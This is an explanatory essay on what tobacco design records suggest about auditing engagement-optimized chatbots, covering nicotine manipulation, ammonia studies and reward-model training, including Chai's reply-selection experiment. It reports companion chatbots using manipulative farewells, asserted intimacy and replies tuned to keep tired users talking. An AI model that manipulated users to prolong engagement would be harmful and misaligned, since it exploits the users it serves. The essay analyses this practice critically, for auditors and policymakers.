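# What Tobacco Product Engineering Records Show About Auditing Engagement-Optimized AI

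## Nicotine, engagement and what an auditor has to show

Nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco, reaches the brain within seconds of a puff. A regular smoker's brain adapts to it, so a few hours without a cigarette bring craving, irritability and trouble concentrating, which the next cigarette relieves for a while. Doctors call this nicotine dependence, and it is a large part of why most attempts to quit fail. The dose affects a cigarette maker's sales, because dependent smokers who get too little nicotine are more likely to change brands or quit, and beginners who get too much feel sick. A company that can set the dose through the blend, the filter and the chemical form of the nicotine can influence how many of its customers come back.

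Internal papers from the large American cigarette makers, many of which came out through lawsuits in the 1990s, record how the companies measured and controlled nicotine delivery while publicly denying that they controlled it. These papers are design records, meaning the memos, messages, code, test results and experiment logs that show how a company made a product and why. Some people now suspect that some developers similarly tune chatbots to keep users talking at the users' expense. The question is what evidence could confirm or rule out that suspicion, and who could obtain it.

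### Companions, assistants and engagement

An AI companion is a chatbot that companies sell, or people use, mainly for relationship, role-play or emotional company. Browning (2026), in the law review article *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, reports that two well-known companions, Replika and Character.AI, have more than 40 million and more than 25 million users respectively. An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that people use mainly for information and tasks. The two categories overlap, since some people also confide in assistants. Browning cites a Harvard Business Review study that ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI in 2025, and a study of ChatGPT in which nearly 80% of conversations concerned practical guidance, information or writing. These findings can both be right, because ChatGPT is only one product and OpenAI did not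 develop it with companionship in mind.

The distinction matters because the same behaviour means different things in an assistant and a companion. If an assistant takes forty messages to fix a spreadsheet formula, something probably went wrong, but someone talking to a companion may want a conversation that long. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, describes relationship-building as their core feature, one that is hard to separate from how the apps hold attention and make money. The apps it evaluated send messages that assert closeness from the outset, prompt users to disclose things about themselves and express concern after users have been away. An auditor who finds such messages has found the product working as advertised, and still has to determine whether it also works against the user's interests.

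Engagement is how much and how often people use a product. Companies measure it by session length, messages sent per person, the share of a month's users who use the product on a given day, and retention, which is the share of new users who return after a fixed time.

Suppose 1,000 people open a companion app for the first time on 1 March, and 180 of them open it on 31 March. The app's 30-day retention is 180 divided by 1,000, or 18%. (Some companies count anyone who came back at any point in the last week of the period. If 260 people did, retention would be 26%, so the figure means little without its definition.) Now suppose the company rewrites the message its chatbot sends when a user says goodbye, and 210 of the next 1,000 new users return on day 30. Retention has risen by three percentage points. If the company rewrote the message to get that rise, it was doing engagement optimization,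 which means changing a product, by training or by design, so that measured engagement rises.

The rise might have another cause, such as a school holiday or a burst of advertising. Companies check for this with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new version over the same period and compare what the two groups do. A well-run test can establish that the new farewell brought the extra 30 people back, but not whether they were glad to be back, unless the company also measured that.

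High engagement alone doesn't show whether a product is useful or harmful. People open maps and calendars every day because they are useful, and a good language tutor and a manipulative companion could both have a retention of 18%. Benefit and harm can also occur together. *Frictionless Love* (2026) analysed 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. Users who treated a companion as a coach or guardian reported practical benefits such as personal growth and help with tasks, but their posts more often contained signs of behavioural addiction, including disruption of daily life and damage to offline relationships. These findings are inferred from posts by people who chose to write in such forums, so they can't show how common the pattern is or what caused it. Still, they make it hard to sort products into useful and harmful ones by looking at use. Heavy use is also not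 the same as addiction. Tews (2026) makes this point against the social media cases in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, and it applies to chatbots as well.

### Four facts

What made the tobacco records so damaging was a combination of evidence about the product, the people who designed it and the people who used it. An auditor of a chatbot would have to establish the same four facts:

- The maker could control the property in question: nicotine delivery in a cigarette, or a chatbot's tendency to prolong or renew use.
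- The maker aimed at more use.
- The maker knew of the harm.
- The design had the intended effect on users.

Any one of these can hold without the others. Tim Kendall, Facebook's first director of monetization, gave evidence to a House of Representatives committee in September 2020. In his statement, *Testimony of Tim Kendall*, he said the company took "a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" and worked to make its service addictive from the outset. He named status updates, photo tagging and likes as features that Facebook added because the business needed people to be more engaged. This is strong evidence of control and aim, from someone in a position to know. He was much more guarded about knowledge, saying he did not believe that he could have known at the time where the work would lead. He asserted that the design raised engagement and made people sick, but he gave the committee no measurements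 of either. He was also recalling events from years earlier, with regret, and a memo written on the day of the decision would be stronger evidence than his memory of it.

Control is perhaps the easiest of the four to establish for a chatbot, because the developer chooses what the training rewards (often using a second model that scores replies) and writes the software around the conversation. But a developer can control a trait without having chosen it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) raises the possibility that human-like cues have become so normal in the industry that designers do not recognize them as an ethical problem, even where they foster addictive behaviour. A clingy reply is therefore poor evidence that the developer aimed to produce it.

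Browning argues that companion companies have strong incentives to prolong conversations because they depend on sustained engagement for revenue and for the conversational data they use to improve their models. That motive is a good reason to investigate, but plenty of companies have incentives they don't act on. An auditor would want evidence closer to the decision, such as a session-length target in a team's goals or an experiment log showing that the team shipped a version because users stayed longer, even though they rated it worse.

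Product liability "turns on two words", "foreseeable" and "knew", write VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Behind the Curtain*, an Axios column. Punitive damages depend on whether a company knew of a danger and shipped the product anyway. They point out that AI executives have warned about their own technology more loudly than any industry before them, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour. But a public warning that AI in general is dangerous is fairly weak evidence here, because an auditor needs to show that the company knew of a specific harm from a specific design at the time of the decision. Such evidence may be scarce. According to *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, AI companies rarely define addiction in a form that they could measure, and rarely monitor whether it occurs on their platforms. A company that never looked has no incriminating results in its files, so an auditor can't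 treat the absence of such results as evidence that the product is harmless.

Outsiders have made more progress on measuring effects. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave, then tested the same tactics in a controlled experiment in which adults chatted with companions. Manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The experiment measured what people did just after a farewell, not whether they became dependent over months. Still, it is evidence that a particular design feature keeps people in a conversation they had started to leave, and the researchers did not need a company's permission to get it. These methods could not show whether anyone at the companies had intended that effect.

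A public denial changes the kind of case that these facts support. When a company has said nothing, the argument is about design: whether the product is unreasonably dangerous, what a safer version would have looked like, and how much harm it did. It becomes an argument about deception once the company has told customers that its product is safe, or that it does not design for more use, and its own records contradict the statement. An investigator can then compare the company's statements with its files from the time, and much of the dispute over the science of addiction matters less. The tobacco companies exposed themselves to this kind of case, and state governments are already trying the approach on AI. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes suits of October 2026 that combine allegations, so far unproven, that the company caused harm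 and that it misled its users.

### Ways of getting the evidence

An outside test examines a product only by using it, as a customer could. Smoking cigarettes by machine and posing as a user of an AI companion are both outside tests. Such a test can reveal a design feature and, with enough users, its effect. It cannot show what the company intended or knew, because the evidence for that is in what people inside the company wrote and measured.

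One way to get a company's internal records is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony. Discovery produced much of what the public knows about cigarette design. But it happens only after someone has sued, usually after the harm, and it has a large exception for privilege, which lets a party withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. A company may try to make awkward research privileged by routing it through its legal department, and courts then have to decide what was really legal advice.

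Many lawsuits settle before a jury hears the evidence. Lawyers call a settlement a consent judgment when a court enters it as its own order and can enforce it. A consent judgment can require a company to do things other than paying money, such as publishing its records or letting in an auditor.

That auditor's access is then the important part. An inside-access audit is an independent examination with access to a company's systems, data, documents and staff, and in principle it could reach all four facts without waiting for a lawsuit. But an agreement can appoint an auditor without granting that access. When Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled with a coalition of state attorneys general in August 2026, it agreed to an independent auditor. In a discussion published the next day as *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at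 Emory University, complained that he could see no monitoring of the company's internal data. This was a first reading, after about an hour with the text, but a clause providing for such monitoring is the one to look for in any similar agreement.

### The comparison with tobacco

People have compared technology with cigarettes since at least 2012, at first without much thought of design records. In June of that year, the media scholar Ian Bogost called the BlackBerry phone the most distinctive "social tic since cigarettes" in a column for The Atlantic, excerpted by his university, Georgia Tech. He was referring to a habit of the hands and some of its glamour. By January 2018 the comparison had become a proposal for regulation. *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes* (Bach, 2018) reported Benioff's argument at Davos that governments should treat social media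 as they had treated cigarettes, an addictive and unhealthy product.

In his 2020 testimony, Kendall moved the comparison to engineering, likening Facebook's ability to deliver incendiary content to the right person at the right moment to the ammonia that cigarette makers added to speed nicotine to the brain. By the following year, the parallel concerned what a company knew and kept to itself. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had taken internal research to the press and to regulators, compared the company with the tobacco industry before a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who had sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, made the same comparison, and Axios' *Why Big Tech is harder to rein in than tobacco* (2021) also names the senators Ed Markey and Cynthia Lummis. Glantz (2021) watched the whole hearing and agreed with them in *Facebook IS like Big Tobacco*,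 drawing on 27 years of research in tobacco industry documents.

The tobacco comparison reached juries in 2026. Vora's *Social Media Companies Face Landmark Child Safety Litigation* (2026) described the plaintiffs' plan to use it in a Los Angeles trial against social media companies. After the verdict against Meta and Google in March, The BMJ's *From tobacco to TikTok* (2026) called the comparison "no longer rhetorical". Senator Markey said that month that Big Tech's "Big Tobacco moment" had arrived. He meant social media, but others soon applied the phrase to AI. ITIF's *The Lawsuits That Could Give AI Its ‘Big Tobacco’ Moment* (2026) records an early June Politico story on suits that treat chatbots as "dangerous products", which quoted the think tank's associate director of AI policy, Michelle Lopes Maldonado. Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) followed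 on 8 June, a week after Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. "Moment" may be the wrong word, since the tobacco settlement of the 1990s came after four decades of litigation, as Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, recalled in the discussion that Hendrix published.

*Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, objects to ranking the harms of other products against those of tobacco, which kills nearly two-thirds of its long-term users. ASH does accept a parallel in how powerful industries behave when regulation threatens their profits. That narrower parallel, about conduct, is the one that design records can test. Axios raised the main doubt about it in 2021, writing that the evidence that tobacco is addictive and toxic is overwhelming, whereas the case against technology companies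 is "considerably murkier and more debatable".

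## How cigarette makers controlled nicotine delivery

Most of the nicotine in a cigarette never reaches the smoker. In 2006 Callicutt and colleagues tested Marlboro Lights that held 11.2 milligrams of nicotine each, and their smoking machine collected 0.82 milligrams, or about 7%. *Effects of Increases of Ammonia and Other Basic Compounds on the Transfer* (Jeong-Im, 2015), a memorandum for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives these figures. The rest of the nicotine burns, drifts off the lit end or stays in the filter and the butt. A designer can therefore change the dose a good deal by changing how much nicotine reaches the smoker, without changing how much is in the tobacco.

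William Farone, who directed applied research at Philip Morris from 1977 to 1984, testified that the company's researchers had identified 57 design parameters that influence the smoke. He described nicotine manipulation as changing the design to make nicotine "go where you want it to go". His testimony appears in the Department of Justice's *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, which defended the government's 2006 court victory over the cigarette companies. The brief distinguishes manipulation from "spiking", or adding nicotine from outside the tobacco. A company could truthfully deny spiking its cigarettes while controlling the dose by other means.

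### Leaf and reconstituted sheet

The simplest way to control nicotine delivery is to choose which leaf to use. American cigarettes combine flue-cured tobacco, which is sweet and slightly acidic, with burley, which has less sugar, and usually some oriental leaf. These types differ in nicotine content, and even within one variety, nicotine varies with the weather and the leaf's position on the stalk.

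A cigarette blend made of 60% leaf with 2% nicotine and 40% leaf with 1% nicotine contains 1.6% nicotine. If the next harvest of the stronger leaf has 2.4%, the blender can keep the blend at 1.6% by cutting that leaf's share to about 43%. This is ordinary quality control. A specification with a nicotine target shows that the company measured nicotine and could hold it steady, but not why it chose that target. Brown & Williamson, the American arm of British American Tobacco, went beyond adjusting proportions and developed Y-1, a tobacco with unusually high nicotine, which gave its blenders a stronger ingredient.

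Reconstituted tobacco sheet gives a manufacturer more control than leaf does. Cigarette factories produce a lot of stems, dust and broken leaf, which they make into sheet, shred and mix back into the blend. In the papermaking method, workers soak this scrap in water to draw out the nicotine and sugars, press the remaining fibre into paper, and then apply the concentrated liquid to the paper. Before they apply the liquid, they can change how much nicotine goes back and add other chemicals. In band casting, they grind the scrap into a slurry, spread it on a moving steel band and dry it. This method needs a binder to hold the sheet together.

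The ammonia often came from diammonium phosphate, a salt that releases it when heated. Jeong-Im puts the salt's typical level at 2.5–3.5% in American paper-type tobacco sheet and 6–8% in band-cast sheet, alongside other ammonia compounds. She reviewed one set of test cigarettes in which sheet made up about a fifth of the blend. A maker could therefore change the chemistry of the smoke without treating the whole leaf.

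### Nicotine against tar

Tar is the part of smoke particles that is left after excluding water and nicotine, and it contains many of the substances that cause cancer. Most of the nicotine is in the same particles, so a filter that traps tar also traps nicotine. A company that reduced tar to advertise a lower level would also reduce nicotine, unless it changed the ratio of nicotine to tar.

The nicotine-to-tar ratio is the nicotine yield divided by the tar yield. A company research plan reprinted in the Congressional Record (1995) gives 0.07 as typical of a broad range of natural leaf. At that ratio, a cigarette with 12 milligrams of tar delivers 0.84 milligrams of nicotine. To deliver 1.2 milligrams with the same tar, the maker has to raise the ratio to 0.10, for example by choosing stronger leaf or putting more nicotine into the sheet.

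The researchers had already run an experiment of this kind, which is close in form to an A/B test. They gave smokers a choice between cigarettes with 0.3 and 1.2 milligrams of nicotine, holding tar at 24 milligrams in both. Preferences varied among smokers, notably by sex and usual brand. Next, the researchers meant to test steps between those two nicotine levels, with the natural ratio of 0.07 as the midpoint, and to divide smokers into groups to establish "optimum ratio levels" for each.

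The plan is good evidence that the company could control the ratio and wanted to find the one smokers liked best. It is weaker evidence that the company wanted the most addictive ratio, since smokers may prefer a cigarette for its taste as well as its nicotine.

Anyone with a smoking machine can calculate a brand's nicotine-to-tar ratio. The Marlboro Lights in the 2006 tests yielded 10.26 milligrams of tar and had a ratio of 0.08. But an outsider can't tell from this ratio whether the maker chose it or it simply resulted from the tobacco leaf.

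### Ammonia and free-base nicotine

Makers could also change the chemical form of the nicotine. In acidic smoke, nearly all the nicotine is protonated, or bound, meaning that each molecule carries an extra proton. Free-base nicotine lacks this proton and evaporates and crosses cell membranes more easily. Ammonia takes up protons, so adding it should convert some of the bound nicotine to free-base nicotine.

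For nicotine dissolved in water, a standard formula gives the size of the shift:

free-base share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pKa − pH))

The pH measures acidity, with lower numbers more acidic, and the pKa is the pH at which half of the nicotine is free-base, about 8.02. The free-base share is 1/(1 + 10^(pKa − pH)). At pH 6.0 the exponent is 2.02, and 10 to that power is about 105, so the share is about 1/106, or 0.9%. The share is 2.9% at pH 6.5 and 8.7% at pH 7.0. Raising the pH from 6.0 to 7.0 therefore multiplies the free-base share by about nine, but more than nine-tenths of the nicotine is still bound at 7.0.

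In 1997, the chemist James Pankow and his colleagues calculated that ammonia could make nicotine in smoke up to 100 times more available, as Perkins reported for the news agency UPI in *Ammonia boosts nicotine from smoke*. The small starting values above help explain this figure, because a share can grow a hundredfold only if it starts at 1% or less. By the formula above, a hundredfold increase starting from pH 6.0 would make nearly all of the nicotine free-base and require a pH of about 9.3. Starting from pH 5.3, where the free-base share is 0.2%, the same increase would bring the share to about 19% and require a pH of about 7.4. No product in the studies that Jeong-Im reviewed reached either level.

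The percentages illustrate only the direction of the change, because pH properly describes water solutions and only about a tenth of smoke is water. Chemists therefore dissolve the smoke in water and measure the solution, draw the smoke over a wet electrode, or measure free-base nicotine and calculate a pH from it. These methods give different results. When Callicutt and colleagues tried two of them on the same cigarettes, the electrode readings were about 0.9 units higher than those from the dissolved smoke. In the formula, that difference alone multiplies the estimated free-base share by about eight. An investigator can use one laboratory's pH figures to rank brands, but not to work out how much free-base nicotine a smoker received.

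The companies cared about free-base nicotine because it enters the bloodstream quickly. In 1964 British American Tobacco's vice president for research wrote to a lawyer for Lorillard, another cigarette maker, that he had no doubt a cigarette's "kick" came from the concentration of nicotine in the blood. That concentration, he wrote, depended on how much nicotine was in the smoke and how quickly it passed into the bloodstream. A company could therefore try to reduce the amount of nicotine and keep the kick by speeding up its absorption.

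### How ammonia got into Marlboro

Philip Morris first wanted ammonia to hold its tobacco sheet together. Diammonium phosphate releases pectin, a natural gum, from the tobacco, and the pectin binds the sheet. A British American Tobacco document quoted in SourceWatch's *Nicotine manipulation* traces the method to a Philip Morris patent of the early 1960s. SourceWatch adds that the company discovered by accident that the chemical also improved the taste of the smoke. *Method for the Determination of Ammonia in Mainstream Cigarette Smoke Using Ion Chromatography* (Watson, Feng and colleagues, 2016) cites two patents on the sheet, dated 1968 and 1969, one of which has "pectin adhesive" in its title.

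In *The secret and soul of Marlboro*, Stevenson and Proctor (2008) list five uses that cigarette makers had for ammonia: bringing out flavours, puffing up tobacco to fill more space, making tobacco sheet, removing nicotine and removing carcinogens. By the early 1960s, they argue, Philip Morris had also begun using it to convert nicotine in smoke to the free-base form. The company could then sell cigarettes with lower tar or nicotine yields that still satisfied smokers. According to *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* (2021), Philip Morris discovered this use while evaluating the effects of the ammonia-treated sheet that it already used in Marlboro.

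If Philip Morris used ammonia in Marlboro before it knew what ammonia did to nicotine, then the ammonia in the early product is not evidence that the company intended that effect. Evidence of intent has to come from what the company did after it found out. A chatbot developer could be in the same position if it made an update for some other reason, discovered that the update also made people stay longer, and then decided to keep it.

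Philip Morris's competitors could see that Marlboro was gaining on them but did not know why. By the mid-1970s, R.J. Reynolds's leading brand, Winston, was losing customers, and people in the industry spoke of "the secret of Marlboro", according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Trial Reveals Secret 'Kick' That Boosted Marlboro Sales*. In a paper stamped "secret", which the anti-smoking web page *How Tobacco Companies Free-base Nicotine* quotes, Reynolds wrote that the growth of Marlboro and Kool had "prompted an intensive study" of rival cigarettes.

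Without anyone's permission, competitors could buy Marlboros in a shop, analyse the tobacco and the sheet, smoke the cigarettes on a machine and compare the results with their own brands. Well-funded chemists who knew what to look for carried out these outside tests. According to Watson and colleagues, they concluded that Philip Morris's "ammonia technology" had raised the pH of Marlboro's smoke.

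Surviving papers show the idea that higher smoke pH increases free nicotine spreading over nearly two decades. In 1973 Claude Teague of Reynolds wrote a research memo whose title linked smoke pH with nicotine "impact", other smoke qualities and cigarette sales. A 1976 Lorillard review stated that free-base nicotine increased as pH rose. A 1984 report covered the "unique differences" of Philip Morris brands, a 1985 study called Project Ship examined branded and experimental American cigarettes, and minutes survive from a 1989 conference on ammonia technology. By 1991 Brown & Williamson was telling its leaf blenders and product developers in a handbook that ammonia "liberates free nicotine".

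The handbook is perhaps the most telling of these because staff use a handbook to do their jobs, whereas a research memo may record one scientist's theory, which managers can ignore. Other papers are more tentative. One industry document quoted by SourceWatch describes free nicotine as "believed to be instantly perceived as nicotine 'kick'", which leaves open whether anyone had tested this.

Sales figures gave the companies a reason to investigate, but didn't show what caused the increases. Watson and colleagues note that Marlboro's market share rose suddenly in the 1960s, when Philip Morris introduced ammonia technology. SourceWatch reports that the company was using the nicotine-enhancing version in Marlboro and Merit by the mid-1970s, and credits it with a rise in sales then. Even if these dates were reconciled, ammonia would not be the only possible explanation, because Marlboro also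 had its cowboy advertisements, one of the most successful campaigns in history. Ammonia also changed the cigarette's taste as well as its nicotine, so it could have increased sales without making Marlboros more addictive.

### The 2006 findings

The US government sued the main cigarette companies in 1999 under a federal racketeering law, accusing them of a decades-long scheme to defraud smokers. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) ruled largely for the government. Her findings on nicotine design cover both a minimum and an optimum dose.

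The minimum was the lowest dose that would sustain addiction. Kessler found that the companies knew that falling below it "could devastate their industry". They therefore designed cigarettes that could deliver nicotine "across a range of doses that would keep smokers addicted", as the Department of Justice quotes her. Their tools included filter design, paper and ventilation holes, which let smokers adjust their own intake.

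Too much nicotine makes smoke harsh and unpalatable, so the optimum dose was not the highest one. Kessler found that even small increases in pH and free-base nicotine made it significantly easier to deliver an "optimum" dose. She also found that the companies had raised smoke pH "with the purpose and intent" of delivering more free-base nicotine and speeding its absorption.

Judge Kessler's conclusion about the companies' purpose is better supported than her conclusion about the effect of small changes in pH. Her evidence of purpose included the companies' own papers and testimony from William Farone, who had held a senior research post at Philip Morris. Finding that ammonia made commercial cigarettes more addictive also requires accepting three claims: that ammonia in the tobacco raises the pH of the smoke, that this frees enough nicotine to matter, and that smokers absorb the nicotine faster.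 Chemists still dispute several of these claims. A federal appeals court upheld the relevant parts of the ruling in 2009, but it did not independently assess the science, because appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error.

Following this finding, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the companies to publish corrections on five topics, including their manipulation of cigarettes "to ensure optimum nicotine delivery".

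### What happened when researchers measured smokers' blood

The industry said publicly that it used ammonia only for flavour, for processing and to make smoke less harsh. Willems, Rambali and colleagues (2006) recount this explanation sceptically in *Significance of ammonium compounds on nicotine exposure to cigarette smokers*. But the flavour explanation also appears in a 1982 internal report by Charles Green, a Reynolds researcher, so it was not just invented for the courtroom. According to the Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco witness says ammonia just for taste*, Green wrote that ammonia made the smoke less irritating and "more chocolate-like", and that Reynolds did not know whether this gave its main competitor an advantage.

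Another Reynolds paper contradicts the pH theory. In 1974, a year after Teague's memo, company researchers compared Camel Filters, which contained ammonia-treated tobacco, with Winstons, which did not, and found little difference in pH.

The chemistry may explain this. Ammonia reacts with sugars in the tobacco to form flavour compounds, so much of it is gone before anyone lights the cigarette. Watson and colleagues tested 50 commercial brands and found that the smoke contained 0.1% to 2.1% as much ammonia as the tobacco under a standard smoking routine, and 1.8% to 5.3% under a more intense routine with larger puffs and blocked ventilation holes. Burning tobacco also produces ammonia of its own. Lauterbach and colleagues, whose work Jeong-Im discusses, suggested that the products of the sugar reactions release acids when they burn, which would neutralise some of the added alkali.

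The largest of the blood tests of nicotine absorption came from the Dutch public health institute RIVM. In *Effect of ammonia in cigarette tobacco on nicotine absorption in human smokers*, van Amsterdam, Sleijffers and colleagues (2011) had 51 regular smokers try two commercial brands on separate occasions. Caballero Smooth Flavor contained 0.89 milligrams of ammonium per gram of tobacco and Gauloises Brunes contained 3.43, nearly four times as much, though both had a declared nicotine yield of 0.7 milligrams. The smokers took six puffs of each cigarette, 30 seconds apart, and held each breath for seven seconds. The researchers monitored puff volumes and took blood samples over time. The total amount of nicotine absorbed did not differ between the brands.

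Because each person smoked both cigarettes, differences between people can't explain the result. Sympathy with the industry is also an unlikely explanation, since two of the researchers, van Amsterdam and Opperhuizen, had worked on the sceptical 2006 review. If ammonia at these levels greatly increased how much nicotine smokers absorb, this study should probably have detected it.

The main criticism of the Dutch study is that both its cigarettes contained a fair amount of ammonia. Inaba, Uchiyama and Kunugita (2018), in *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers of and sidestream smoke*, point out that the Dutch researchers tested no product with a very low level, and argue that ammonia's influence on absorption therefore remains unknown. They measured an average of 0.30 milligrams per gram in eight Natural American Spirit brands, about a third of the level in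 the Dutch study's low-ammonia cigarette. If most of ammonia's effect comes with the first small addition, comparing cigarettes with 0.89 and 3.43 milligrams per gram could miss it.

The study also provided less evidence about the speed of nicotine delivery, which free-base nicotine is supposed to change. The researchers drew blood from veins, but inhaled nicotine reaches the brain through the arteries within seconds, before it shows up in a vein in the arm. The seven-second breath-hold may also have reduced any difference by giving slowly absorbed nicotine more time to enter the blood. An entry in the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met mensen that closely matches the study lists a planned hold of only two seconds.

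In 2012, McKinney and colleagues tested whether ammonia speeds nicotine delivery by sampling arterial blood from 34 smokers every second or two after each puff. They found no significant difference in nicotine levels between cigarettes made with ammonia-treated tobacco sheet and cigarettes without it, even though the treated cigarettes produced nearly twice as much ammonia in their smoke. The smokers inhaled through a custom-built device, which may not reproduce normal smoking, and a company applying to sell a product submitted the article to the FDA. Despite these limitations, the study is the most direct test of the speed claim. Armitage and colleagues also found no significant difference in 2004, but with only ten smokers they could have missed a modest effect.

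Jeong-Im reviewed all three blood studies for the FDA and found no conclusive evidence that ammonia compounds at typical American levels substantially increase the nicotine available to smokers. She cautioned, however, that the products' pH ranged only from about 5.3 to 6.3, which by the formula above means a free-base share of 0.2% to 1.9%. None of the studies included a cigarette with enough ammonia to be sure of changing the free-base level, so nobody knew whether their methods could detect an effect. Many of the cigarettes were also highly ventilated, and the extra air may have diluted the smoke enough to hide a difference. She cited Philip Morris experiments, described in a 1991 memo, in which ammonia-treated tobacco released more nicotine as gas, though these measured smoke in glass tubes, not in people.

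Dixon, Lambing and Seeman (2014), in *On the Transfer of Nicotine from Tobacco to the Smoker*, go further than Jeong-Im, concluding that the ammonia compounds used in sheet add flavour and do not increase the amount, rate or efficiency of nicotine transfer. This is a reasonable reading of the blood tests, but it gives more weight to the lack of a detected difference than the tests' narrow range allows. It also leaves open whether ammonia encouraged smoking in some other way. Malta's Environmental Health Directorate's *Ammonium Compounds* calls the evidence on absorption "conflicting" and argues that an additive that makes smoke more pleasant can do harm simply by leading people to smoke more.

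The records are stronger evidence of what the companies intended and believed than that ammonia worked. Researchers at Reynolds and Brown & Williamson thought that free-base nicotine gave a cigarette its kick, and their companies invested in ammonia technology. They may have been wrong about how much difference it made in the products they sold. Companies could still control nicotine through the tobacco blend, the reconstituted tobacco sheet and the nicotine-to-tar ratio, whether or not ammonia changed smokers' blood nicotine levels. Nobody in the dispute over ammonia doubts that smokers absorb nicotine.

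### Which records support which facts

The engineering papers provide the least evidence about whether companies knew of the harm. A chart of smoke pH shows that a chemist understood nicotine's form, but it does not show that anyone at the company understood what dependence does to people. An investigator needs a different sort of memo to show that, such as the 1963 one in which Brown & Williamson's general counsel called nicotine "an addictive drug". The table sorts the main types of record by the four facts an auditor has to establish.

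| Type of record | Example | Fact it supports best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and handbooks | Brown & Williamson's 1991 handbook | Control, and sometimes aim if the text gives a reason | Whether users responded as the company expected |
| Competitor analyses | The 1984 report on Philip Morris brands | Control, because a rival found the feature in the finished product | Why Philip Morris put it there |
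| Research memos | The plan to vary the nicotine-to-tar ratio | Aim, and knowledge of harm if the memo discusses addiction | Whether managers acted on it, and its effect unless the memo reports measurements on smokers |
| Sales correlations | Teague's 1973 memo on smoke pH and sales | Aim, because they show what the company thought was worth copying | Whether the feature caused the sales |

Sales correlations are the weakest evidence of an effect because many other things changed while Marlboro grew. A cigarette maker could have gotten better evidence by selling treated and untreated versions in similar towns, under the same name and with the same advertising, and counting repeat purchases. That would have been slow and expensive, but a chatbot developer can make the same kind of comparison with an ordinary A/B test.

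## How a chatbot is trained to keep people talking

A chatbot developer learns how people respond to its product just by running the service, because every message passes through its computers. It can record what a user typed, whether they pressed thumbs-up or asked for a different reply, when they left, and whether they came back the next day. It can then use those records to change how the chatbot replies.

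### From a click to a trained model

The developer first decides which replies count as good. Suppose a reply scores 1 if the user answered it and 0 if not. Software can apply this rule to millions of conversations without anyone reading them.

The developer then uses the labelled replies to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores a possible next reply based on the conversation so far. Under this rule, the score estimates the chance that the user will write back.

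Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. In reply selection, the chatbot drafts several replies and the software sends the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers many prompts, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A developer can quickly switch off reply selection, but reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. Either way, the developer usually A/B tests the new version against the old one, and then someone decides whether to launch it.

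Large developers combine several signals when they train a chatbot. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the replies. How the trained chatbot behaves depends on how much weight each signal gets.

A small example shows why. Suppose a developer scores replies like this:

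score = quality + λ × chance that the user returns tomorrow

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to the chance that the user will return. Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she should go to bed. Reply A wishes her good night, and has a quality of 0.8 and a 0.30 chance of bringing her back. Reply B asks what she had been about to say about her sister, and has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.50 chance of bringing her back. A scores 0.8 + 0.30λ and B scores 0.6 + 0.50λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 1. For example, A leads 0.95 to 0.85 when λ is 0.5, but B leads 1.35 to 1.25 when λ is 1.5.

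Nobody wrote reply B or told the chatbot to keep tired people awake. Someone changed one number, perhaps without a thought for bedtimes.

An investigator who found λ in a company's files couldn't tell from its size alone how heavily the company weighted return visits, because the size depends on the scales used. If the developer marked quality out of 100, B would win only once λ exceeded 100. A λ of zero wouldn't rule out engagement optimization either. The quality scores may come from users, who may rate flattery highly. Or the company may train ten versions with no term for return visits and launch the one whose users came back most.

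### Chai's experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In March 2023, when the app had millions of daily users, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues described in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company used reply selection to keep users talking. They wrote that engagement and entertainment were the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot.

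The researchers started with GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. For the reward model, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, the threshold that worked best. In a conversation with twelve replies, the first ten would count as engaging and the last two as failures. Some users must have left for reasons unrelated to the replies, but these cases matter less with millions of examples.

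The chatbot drafted four replies each time, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Drafting eight replies instead of four made conversations about 7% longer but doubled the computing cost. Adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

The researchers randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model, usually for twelve hours. A reward model trained on 12 million labelled replies made conversations 51% longer. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while each tenfold increase in the reward model's size added only 5. This gives some support to Browning's argument that companion companies want long conversations partly for the data.

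User ratings helped much less. The app asked for star ratings on 5% of replies, and users gave the top mark to 84% of those they rated. A reward model that predicted top marks had no clear effect on conversation length.

In a longer experiment, the researchers gave separate groups of new users different reward models and followed them for 30 days. Each group in their retention tests had at least 10,000 people. The table shows the changes relative to having no reward model.

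| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
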